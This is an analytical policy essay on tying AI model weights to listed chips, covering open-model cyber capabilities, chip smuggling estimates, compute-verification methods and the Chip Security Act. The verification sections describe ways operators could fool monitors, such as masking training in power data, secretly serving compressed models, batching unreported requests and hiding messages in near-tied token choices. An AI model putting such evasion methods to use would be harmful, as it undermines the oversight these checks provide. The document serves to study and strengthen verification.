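Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Its internal evaluations of earlier open models had found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

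In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that GLM-5.2's successor, the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee also says that anyone can remove the open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

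If Anthropic had bound Mythos Preview to listed chips from the beginning, then for about five months the list would have covered nearly every place where anyone could use a model that skilled at building exploits. After that, it would have covered only the places where people could use Mythos Preview, and missed other models with the same skill. Measured by Epoch AI's broader cyber index, the period would have been six or seven months.

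### The hardware a strong open model needs

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion weights. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models, states that the model fits on one server with eight H200 or eight H20 chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules.

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is almost four times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights. It barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Nvidia's instructions for running it on H200s specify 32 chips, which is still a small installation that would fit in a few racks.

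Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then selling for under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

### Developers and chips outside the scheme

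Inspectors also can't tell where a closed model runs if its developer hasn't joined the scheme. They may know which data centres the developer uses, but they have no technical reason to believe that the model runs only there. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, fewer new models would spread around the world, but the restricted ones would run in Chinese data centres that foreign inspectors probably couldn't enter.

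ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, though the rented ones could be in a registry. Chips from China's own supply chain are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity, and that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory.

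Older and consumer chips often lack the protected keys that binding requires. Nvidia's first GPU with a trusted execution environment was the H100, and gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 don't offer one. A bound model can't run on these chips, but any model that doesn't need a key can, and the inspector won't know about that inference. The same is true of a smuggled chip, unless it was already in the permitted set when it disappeared.

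### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two calculations. The first, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), adds up public allegations about chips that left lawful supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives 700,000.

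The uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists discover between 10% and 80% of diverted computing capacity, with a median of 25%. Two cases, one involving servers from Super Micro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Many of the allegations have not been proved in court.

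Other estimates are similar. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. An error in the CNAS work could affect all three estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its resale calculation partly on the CNAS method.

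Even the low estimates are large compared with the number of chips one model needs. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips, enough for about 58,000 eight-chip servers. Many of the older chips have too little memory for a single server to hold GLM-5.3, but their owners could connect several servers or choose a smaller model.

### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage can be written as a fraction:

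coverage = inference on located chips in permitted sets ÷ all the inference one cares about

The result depends on what the inspector counts. In an invented world, people generate 100 trillion tokens a day. Developers have bound several leading models, and the inspector has located every chip those models can run on. A token from a small model takes one unit of computing and a token from a large one takes more:

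| Source of the tokens | Tokens per day (trillions) | Computing per token | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound models | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Closed models outside the scheme | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Large open models in data centres | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Small open models on other hardware | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The inspector knows every place where a bound model can run, but coverage is only 40% when measured by tokens. Measured by the amount of computation, it is 400 ÷ 640, or about 63%. Someone studying AI's effect on office work might prefer the token figure, while someone planning electricity supply might prefer the computation figure.

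Coverage for a particular danger counts only the models capable of causing it. Suppose only the closed models can write a certain kind of cyberattack at first. Coverage of that ability is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. When the large open models gain the ability too, coverage drops to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, even though every bound model is as secure as before.

Inference outside the fraction isn't always secret. The 30 trillion tokens from large open models may come from well-known cloud data centres whose chips are all in a registry.

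The numerator is much easier to estimate than the denominator, because operators of permitted chips can report how many tokens they generate, but nobody has a count of the rest. If the uncovered models in the example produced 120 trillion tokens a day instead of 60 trillion, coverage would be 25%, but the bound models' records would be the same.

### The objection from efficient models

If a useful model can run on hardware that is too common to track, knowing where the large data centres are may not help much. *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same work on a single server. The committees' report also describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial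 institutions that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Ordinary commercial use can take just as little computing. If Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output each, a single chip producing 1,000 tokens per second would generate them in about 22 hours. A real service needs extra capacity for busy periods and for processing customers' messages, but a global company's assistant might still run on one or two servers.

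The hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on demanding benchmarks had been falling by a factor of five to ten per year. If the number of chips needed fell fivefold each year, matching the abilities of a model at Scher and Thiergart's threshold of about 64 chips would take 13 chips after one year and three after two. The number of chips probably falls more slowly than that, because part of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers.

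At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called his estimate conservative. This is one speaker's forecast, but Epoch AI's 2025 finding about gaming cards would suggest an earlier date.

Defenders of chip tracking can reply that running the most capable models, or large numbers of copies, still takes many advanced chips. A million agents, each producing 50 tokens per second, together produce 50 million tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, that takes 50,000 chips and about 50 megawatts, not counting cooling. At the same rate, a group with one eight-chip server could run 160 agents.

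Spending by the leading developers somewhat supports this reply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Falling prices have clearly not reduced the company's demand for chips. But the total includes training and research and reflects demand from a very large number of customers, so it doesn't show how few chips someone would need to do harm with one copy of a model.

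The objection and the reply are right about different dangers. Tracking large data centres offers little protection if a few copies of last year's model are enough to do harm, as they may be for writing an exploit. If the danger requires the newest model or a million agents, most of the necessary chips will probably be in large buildings. A government could reasonably adopt a list of permitted chips to address the second kind of danger, even if it had given up on the first.

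### Outside evidence of hidden inference

Someone who runs a model outside the permitted chips may leave traces, such as electricity use. Ten thousand chips in one place need 10 megawatts plus cooling, which a power company would notice. An eight-chip server needs about 8 kilowatts, less than some home chargers for electric cars. Copies of a model don't have to communicate with one another, so an operator could spread the 10,000 chips over 1,250 rooms. Electricity use also doesn't show whether the hardware is running a stolen model, running an open one, or mining cryptocurrency.

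Satellite images can reveal the cooling equipment, generators and power lines of a large data centre, but not a few racks in an existing factory. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a large site once they know about it. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such an estimate does not show which models the site runs.

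Smuggling investigations provide better evidence about chips. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. According to press reports cited in *Diversion and resale*, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap suggests that about 50,000 chips went elsewhere, but it doesn't show where they went or what they are running.

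Such evidence often arrives late. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but did not announce charges until 2026. CNAS reports that some smugglers also took simple precautions, such as using foreign shell companies and labelling their shipments as tea or toys.

Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden site exists, and that investigators would have a 25% chance of discovering it within a year, borrowing Epoch AI's median for smuggling. If a year passes without a discovery, the chance that the site exists falls only to

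(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%.

With an 80% chance of discovery, it would fall to about 5%.

A thief might also offer a stolen model for sale. Investigators could pose as customers, send the model unusual questions and compare its answers with the original's. A close match would be a good lead, but a distilled model might also give similar answers, and a thief could fine-tune the stolen model to make it respond differently. This method works only if the thief seeks customers, which an intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to do.

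## From where a model runs to what it is doing

Suppose a developer has bound a model to 10,000 chips in forty data centres, the binding works as intended, and an inspector knows where every chip is. The inspector can then say where the model's inference happens, but needs other evidence to establish how much inference there is, what people use it for and who asked for it.

### A customer abroad and a chip in Virginia

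A company in a country under American export controls could open an account through a foreign intermediary and send its questions to a permitted chip in Virginia. The chip would respond to its hourly pings and remain in its building. The binding, identity and location premises would all be true, but the company would still receive its answers 11,000 km away, because a ping measures the distance to the chip rather than to the person using it.

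Chinese companies already legally rent chips in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that data centres in the United States provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. The Center attributes most of that share to ByteDance. It expects the company's rented capacity in the United States to match roughly 60,000 top-end Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the figure could be as low as 10,000 or as high as 200,000. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported in November on a new rule against such remote access, but the rule covers only data centres outside the United States.

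Using chips remotely differs from possessing them because the operator can keep logs, refuse a request or close the account. A remote user of a bound model also never gets the weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that there was "largely no difference" between remote use and possession, which is roughly true for a customer who only wants some computing done.

The operator in Virginia knows the account name, payment details and network address, all of which may belong to the intermediary. Avellar and Grunewald treat checks on a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks, and their ratings suggest that location is the easiest. They rate pings and on-site inspections as highly effective and identity checks on customers as moderately effective. They give their lowest rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. They rate audits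 of how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer somewhat higher, but export enforcement doesn't use such audits yet. A bill described in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, but they would have to notice it first.

Even an inspector who knows a customer's correct name may not know what the customer is using the chips for. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, so some of the chips it rents may serve that business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory. The text of a request can also be ambiguous. A request to find a flaw in a web browser could come from the browser's maintainers or from someone planning to attack its users, and an inspector would probably need to know both the request and the customer to tell which.

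### Visits and meters

With a finite list of chips, inspectors at least know where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks: checking that declared uses are accurate and within the rules, checking that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and looking for hidden data centres. Since binding makes the third task much less important, inspectors can spend their time at the forty known sites, where they can count chips, install meters and interview staff.

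Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up replica servers and had one of them impersonate an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors obtain the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival.

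Meters work between visits, and the most detailed kind would be inside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure processor that issues a receipt for each inference job and can confirm that the chip was idle or offline the rest of the time. This needs new hardware. Performance counters in existing chips might serve a similar purpose, but Gloria Z points to an attack called CounterSEVeillance, which used such counters to extract secrets from a trusted execution environment.

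A power meter on the cable that feeds a building reveals less, but the operator doesn't control it. In training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even as it drifts, tested on simulated five-minute recordings. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to be running inference, with false alarms in 1% of honest recordings.

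Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding training from the detector. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, this method also took 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. Nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre. It also can't distinguish between kinds of inference, since a chip generating a phishing email presumably draws about as much power as one generating a school report.

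Another approach tests what a chip has in its memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which an inspector fills part of the chip's memory with random data that can't be compressed. The inspector then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment, and the chip has to combine it with scattered pieces of the data. The chip can respond in time only if the data are still in its own fast memory. If these data and the declared model together fill that memory, there is no room for a second model. But operators normally use the spare memory for customers' conversations, so frequent tests would slow the service down.

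### Checking reported tokens against capacity

With a known number of chips, an inspector can compare the use that an operator reports with the most the chips could have done. In an invented example, each of the 10,000 permitted chips can produce at most 1,000 tokens per second, which gives a ceiling for one day of

10,000 chips × 1,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 864 billion tokens.

If the operator billed customers for 900 billion tokens from this model in a day, either the assumed top speed would be too low or some of the tokens would have come from chips that aren't on the list.

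Usually the reported figure will be below the ceiling. Suppose it is 504 billion tokens. To see whether the chips also did something else, the inspector converts everything into chip-hours:

| Use of the chips in one day | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available (10,000 chips × 24 hours) | 240,000 |
| Generating 504 billion reported tokens | 140,000 |
| Processing customers' prompts | 15,000 |
| Idle or switched off, according to meters | 76,000 |
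| Unexplained | 9,000 |

The unexplained time is 3.75% of the total, equivalent to 375 chips working all day on something the operator didn't report. They could have produced about 32 billion tokens. But the gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips rarely run at top speed. If the average speed was 940 tokens per second instead of 1,000, the reported tokens took about 148,900 chip-hours and the gap almost disappears. The inspector can therefore detect hidden work of this size only by knowing the real average speed to within a few per cent.

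Without the meters, the operator could describe all 85,000 chip-hours that aren't reported inference as idle time. Those chip-hours are enough for 306 billion tokens.

A dishonest operator can also make its reported work appear to account for all of the chips' time. It could report tokens that the chips never produced, to cover time spent on other work. It could serve customers with a faster, compressed version of the model and use the time saved for something else. Chips handle many requests together in a batch, and one more request often takes little extra time, so the operator could run unreported requests alongside reported ones. Detecting any of this requires evidence about individual outputs.

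### Sealed computation step by step

The sealed-computation proposal provides such evidence for a customer who wants to know where one answer came from. It uses two programs in the same trusted execution environment. The workload runs the model, and its code can stay secret. The "embassy" is a small program that has public code and can cut the workload off from the network. The customer trusts the embassy but not the workload.

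1. **Request.** The customer encrypts the prompt so that reading it takes two keys, one from the workload and one from the embassy. The request also contains a random number that hasn't been used before.
2. **Sealing.** The workload can't read the prompt yet, so it requests a seal. The embassy blocks all its connections except the one between them, then hands over the missing key and a signed statement of the time, the location and the software in use.
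3. **Unsealing.** When the answer is ready, the workload sends the embassy a digest of it. The embassy reopens the connections and signs another statement, which contains the digest, the time and the location.
4. **Response.** The workload sends the customer the answer and both statements. The customer checks the signatures, the software and the random number, and confirms that the answer matches the digest.

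The statement from the sealing step proves that the workload was already isolated by the time it could read the prompt, so no other machine could have prepared the answer in advance. The statement from the unsealing step proves that the answer was final before the connections reopened, so the workload can't have replaced it with one from elsewhere. Both contain the customer's random number, which prevents the operator from reusing old statements.

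Together, the statements limit when and where the workload could have run and which AI chip it could have used. The answer came from inside that environment between the two recorded times, but the workload may have waited for a minute before starting. The embassy can read the identifier built into the AI chip, but this shows only that the workload used no other AI chip. It might have returned a stored reply without using that one either. The location is no more exact than the pings it comes from.

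Besides the embassy's code, the customer has to trust the operating system beneath it to keep the workload from breaking out, the processor to keep the machine's owner from tampering with either program, and the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips. The proposal acknowledges that capable states probably know ways to break such protections, so for now it assumes that no state is interfering with the request.

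In the Virginia case, the certificate would confirm that the answer came from Virginia. The proposal also lets the embassy ask for the result of a location check on the customer. But a company abroad could rent an ordinary server in Ohio, pass the check there and forward the answers home.

### Network taps

An inspector from a rival country may not trust any chip that the other side owns or makes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the network cables instead. A gateway device would sit where a data centre's network meets the outside world and compute a digest of all the data passing in either direction. The inspector would receive only the digests, while the operator would have to store the data.

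Later, the inspector picks some digests at random. The operator must submit the matching data to a separate, secure computing facility, which checks the data against the digests and repeats the computation to see whether the declared model gives the same answers. A record falsified afterwards wouldn't match its digest.

The operator also needs to know that the gateway isn't leaking secrets, so a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector. The gateway rewrites the data's timing and spare header fields to stop the operator from smuggling out messages. Each side relies on processors it trusts and on simple optical parts that both can examine.

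By the same calculation as for a random sample of chips, an inspector who checks 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding a false one if 0.1% are false, however many records there are. If the 504 billion tokens in the example were answers of 1,000 tokens each, the inspector would check one answer in 157,500. But 0.1% of those answers is still 504,000 a day. Sampling therefore works well for showing how a data centre is used overall, but is unlikely to find a single conversation in which someone planned an attack.

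Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage could be a larger burden. A chatbot service often sends each token in its own package with about 200 bytes of extra data, so 504 billion tokens a day would add about 100 terabytes daily.

The gateway makes it hard to send the results of hidden computation out through the monitored cables, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. Somebody also has to guard the building against secret transmitters and people carrying out drives, since the results could leave that way instead. Taps on the connections between individual chips would reveal more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes them as very difficult to install because those links carry terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which makes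 them a more realistic place for a tap.

### Why a repeated computation may not match

Repeating a computation is hard because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the program usually picks each token partly at random. The operator and inspector can remove this part by using the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

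The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Chips round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random choice of tokens, and gave 80 different answers.

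Their method measures how large a disagreement is instead of demanding a perfect match. For each possible next token i, the program calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, gᵢ is a random number that follows from the seed, and T, the temperature, sets how much the random number matters. The program picks the token with the highest z. The inspector feeds the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, calculates the same values and finds the gap

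δ = z(inspector's token) − z(reported token).

δ is zero if the tokens agree and small if rounding changed the outcome of a close choice. Large values of δ are more common if the operator used a different model, so the inspector averages δ over many tokens to detect this.

### An experiment with altered models

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three language models with about 8 to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine set-ups, producing about a million tokens per set-up. Some set-ups had no fault but used other chips or software, to show how much variation is innocent. Others contained a fault, such as compressing the weights to four bits each, using the wrong seed or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The researchers calibrated the detector on half of the tokens and tested it on the other half. They scored it at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on a scale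 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The detector scored above 0.999 at recognising four-bit compression from 300 tokens of output, or a few paragraphs of text. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler faults, such as storing only the model's working memory in a shorter format, because more than 95% of the tokens are often the same with and without a minor fault.

The results were weaker for the largest model when the honest set-ups included different types of chip. The detector still found the compressed weights, but couldn't reliably recognise the small change in temperature. It could do so when the operator and inspector used the same type of chip and the same software. An inspector who wants to catch small deviations should therefore know which chips the operator uses, and could get this information from a list of permitted chips.

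This makes it risky for an operator to free up capacity by secretly serving a compressed model. The check also takes the inspector little compute, because a chip can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one. Even at the speed of writing, the 3,200 sampled answers would take less than an hour of chip time. A match shows that the declared model could have produced the answer with that seed, but not which chip produced it or what else that chip was doing.

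### Exact matches and cryptographic proofs

Any tolerance for rounding leaves some room for cheating. For example, an operator could hide a message in the choices between tokens that are almost equally likely. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the tolerance is often unnecessary. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of the model among chips and the batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal service, so the operator would need to log only one extra number per step. A few programs for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in an unpredictable order.

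Since batch size affects the rounding, an unreported request in a batch may change the results of the reported ones. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the prompt-processing stage. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip, so the inspector doesn't need the same hardware as the operator. The complete test used a model with only four billion weights.

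Cryptographic proofs could replace repetition. The operator would attach a proof that the answer came from the declared model, and the inspector could check it without seeing the weights. But one system took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a few randomly chosen pieces of the computation. In its run with a 70-billion-weight model, it proved five of 163 pieces, three of them drawn at random from a pool of 161. If one piece in that pool was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or about 2%. An operator who falsified one such piece in every answer would have a 95% chance of being caught after about 160 answers had been checked. The operator must commit to the whole computation before learning which pieces the inspector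 will choose. Otherwise, the operator could keep trying until the selection missed the false piece.

### What a monitor has to see

To find out what people use a model for, a person or a program has to read the prompts and answers. These may contain medical notes, unreleased software or state secrets, and a main purpose of trusted execution environments is to keep outsiders from reading them. An inspector standing next to a machine that uses one can learn which chip it is, which software it has loaded, how much power it draws, and when and how much data it sends, but can't read the conversations, which stay encrypted.

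Private inference may also conflict with network taps. The gateway can record encrypted traffic, but the secure facility can read the sampled records only if the operator stores the keys. If a service is built so that even its operator can't read customers' prompts, the operator presumably won't have those keys. Somebody would have to keep them for the inspector, and customers may not accept that.

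Gloria Z argues that monitoring and privacy can coexist if the monitor runs inside the trusted execution environment. A filter there could check every prompt, and a log could record how much computing each job used. The inspector would use attestation to verify that these programs are running, without reading any conversations. Customers could also prove that they are authorised without linking their names to their prompts. In the Virginia case, the service could require a signature from an organisation that had checked the customer's identity, although an intermediary with a valid signature could still pass the answers on.

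Gloria Z, whose study was part of a MIRI fellowship, also has serious doubts about such a system. Attestation covers only what goes into the digest, and outside auditors of WhatsApp's private AI service stressed that settings left out of the digest can change what the software does. A filter may be present but not in use. Even a working filter doesn't cover a second virtual machine on the same chip. Finding out who sent a request is also harder with private services, which try to hide this so that an attacker can't single out a customer.

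Her greatest concern is that outsiders can't check how a chip was designed and made. Some companies now publish designs for security components, but manufacturing remains opaque. She thinks continued testing can fix many of the known flaws in trusted execution environments. She sees no settled design for proving that an operator has declared all its work, even at a single known data centre.

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about the technical methods. They think an operator could probably get around both on-chip monitoring and external devices until researchers have made substantial progress, and they suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as checks that need less preparation. They also warn that monitoring could expose secrets and concentrate power. Partly for that reason, they consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That limit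 would spare most companies and private users, but it would also miss a small group using an open-weight model on a single rented server to write exploits.

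## Laws, agreements and control of the list

No law requires a developer to tie a model to identified chips. The closest thing is the Chip Security Act, an American bill meant to keep exported AI chips out of China and other forbidden destinations. At best, it would help establish where chips are, because it doesn't cover which models they run.

### The progress of the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July the Senate's version of the defence bill was likely to include it, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

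The final House version of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), came out on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within the week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that this version includes the Chip Security Act, and predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. The Act becomes law only if both chambers pass the defence bill and the president signs it.

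A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The Chip Security Act has already passed the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped.

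*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a complete version of the Act in June. Negotiators may have changed some of the wording before December, but the June version shows in detail how the scheme would work.

### Which chips it covers and how exporters could comply

The June text covers advanced AI chips already under American export controls, and computers that contain them, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches. The duty begins when a chip leaves the United States and continues if someone re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

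Each such chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which can be one of four things:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to use the chips
- periodic statements, from an American company or another firm that the Commerce Department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

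The text calls the companies' statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to a chip's signed proof of its identity. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could probably use this option if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Newsroom America describes pings as the toughest of the options. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions, such as pings where smuggling is common and company statements elsewhere.

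Earlier drafts were stricter. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) required a mechanism that permits location verification, while the 2026 text also accepts an inspection or a company's assurance.

The deadlines are long for an industry whose newly sold computing capacity doubles every nine months:

| Step in the June text | Deadline | If the president signs on 31 December 2026 |
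|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exports | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

The text specifies that the department does not have to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or a location check that needs new hardware, but it doesn't forbid these measures. It also leaves the department's other powers over exports unchanged. The department could waive the text's requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

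### "Periodic" inspections and an optional record

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that the House committee approved in March. Rehman has no legal training and presents the post as a quick reading of the bill, but its main point is easy to check against the text. The bill provides for "periodic" audits, which would allow visits on a predictable date, such as the first Monday of every quarter. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day or set up replicas, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Rehman wants inspections at random times or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, but the June text still uses the word "periodic".

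The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, because an unannounced audit can also be periodic, but it might have trouble paying for many audits. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, expects the Act to require ten more full-time employees, at a total of $12 million over 2026–2031 (CBO, 2026). They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Unless the department found more money, exporters or the auditors hired by exporters would presumably make most of the visits.

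Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the basic mechanisms, and later versions give it a year. These are upper limits, so the department could act sooner if it chose to.

The March text also required the final rule to make companies report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty, a change that gets less attention. Without this duty, an exporter could find that 200 chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under the Act to tell anyone.

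The criticism that matters most for locating models is that the record of chips is optional. The department may keep a list of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and may require companies to supply the information. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it.

### What the Act would reveal about a bound model

Even a compulsory record would cover only part of a typical permitted set. If a developer had bound a model to chips in forty data centres, thirty of them in the United States, the Act would not cover the chips in those thirty, because it exempts chips in the country. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, that exemption covers most of the world's recent AI chips.

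For the remaining ten data centres, the mechanisms only have to show that the chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination, so a chip that moved from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta could pass every check. This is enough to enforce export controls, where the question is whether a chip is in China, but an inspector who wants to know where a model runs needs the chip's address.

The Act would still make it easier to bind models to chips. If exporters choose pings, there will be landmark servers in many countries and firmware that can answer their pings, and a developer could use both. The developer could also write stricter terms into its contracts, such as hourly pings and notice of every move, and withhold the model's key from any data centre that refused those terms.

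The defence bill's other chip provisions don't deal with models either. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official as saying that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Such a licence depends on who is using the chip, which could be running any model.

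### Conditions on weights held abroad

A government could attach conditions to the model as well as the chips. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open weights and made exceptions for companies from the United States and some close allies. In May, just before most companies had to comply, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

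A licence for weights is hard to enforce if the weights are an ordinary file, because nobody can tell whether someone copied the file after it arrived. Binding would give the government something to check. Suppose an American developer wants to serve a model from 2,000 chips in a foreign data centre. The licence could set these conditions:

1. The weights leave the country only in encrypted form.
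2. The key server stays in the United States and releases the key only to the 2,000 listed chips.
3. Each chip passes a location check before it receives the key.
4. The operator reports failed chips and hands them over for destruction.
5. Guards and cameras protect the building, and inspectors may visit without notice.

The developer would accept most of these because it doesn't want the model stolen. The chips are few, new and in one building, and the operator wants to keep the contract. This use of the arrangement probably needs the least new technology.

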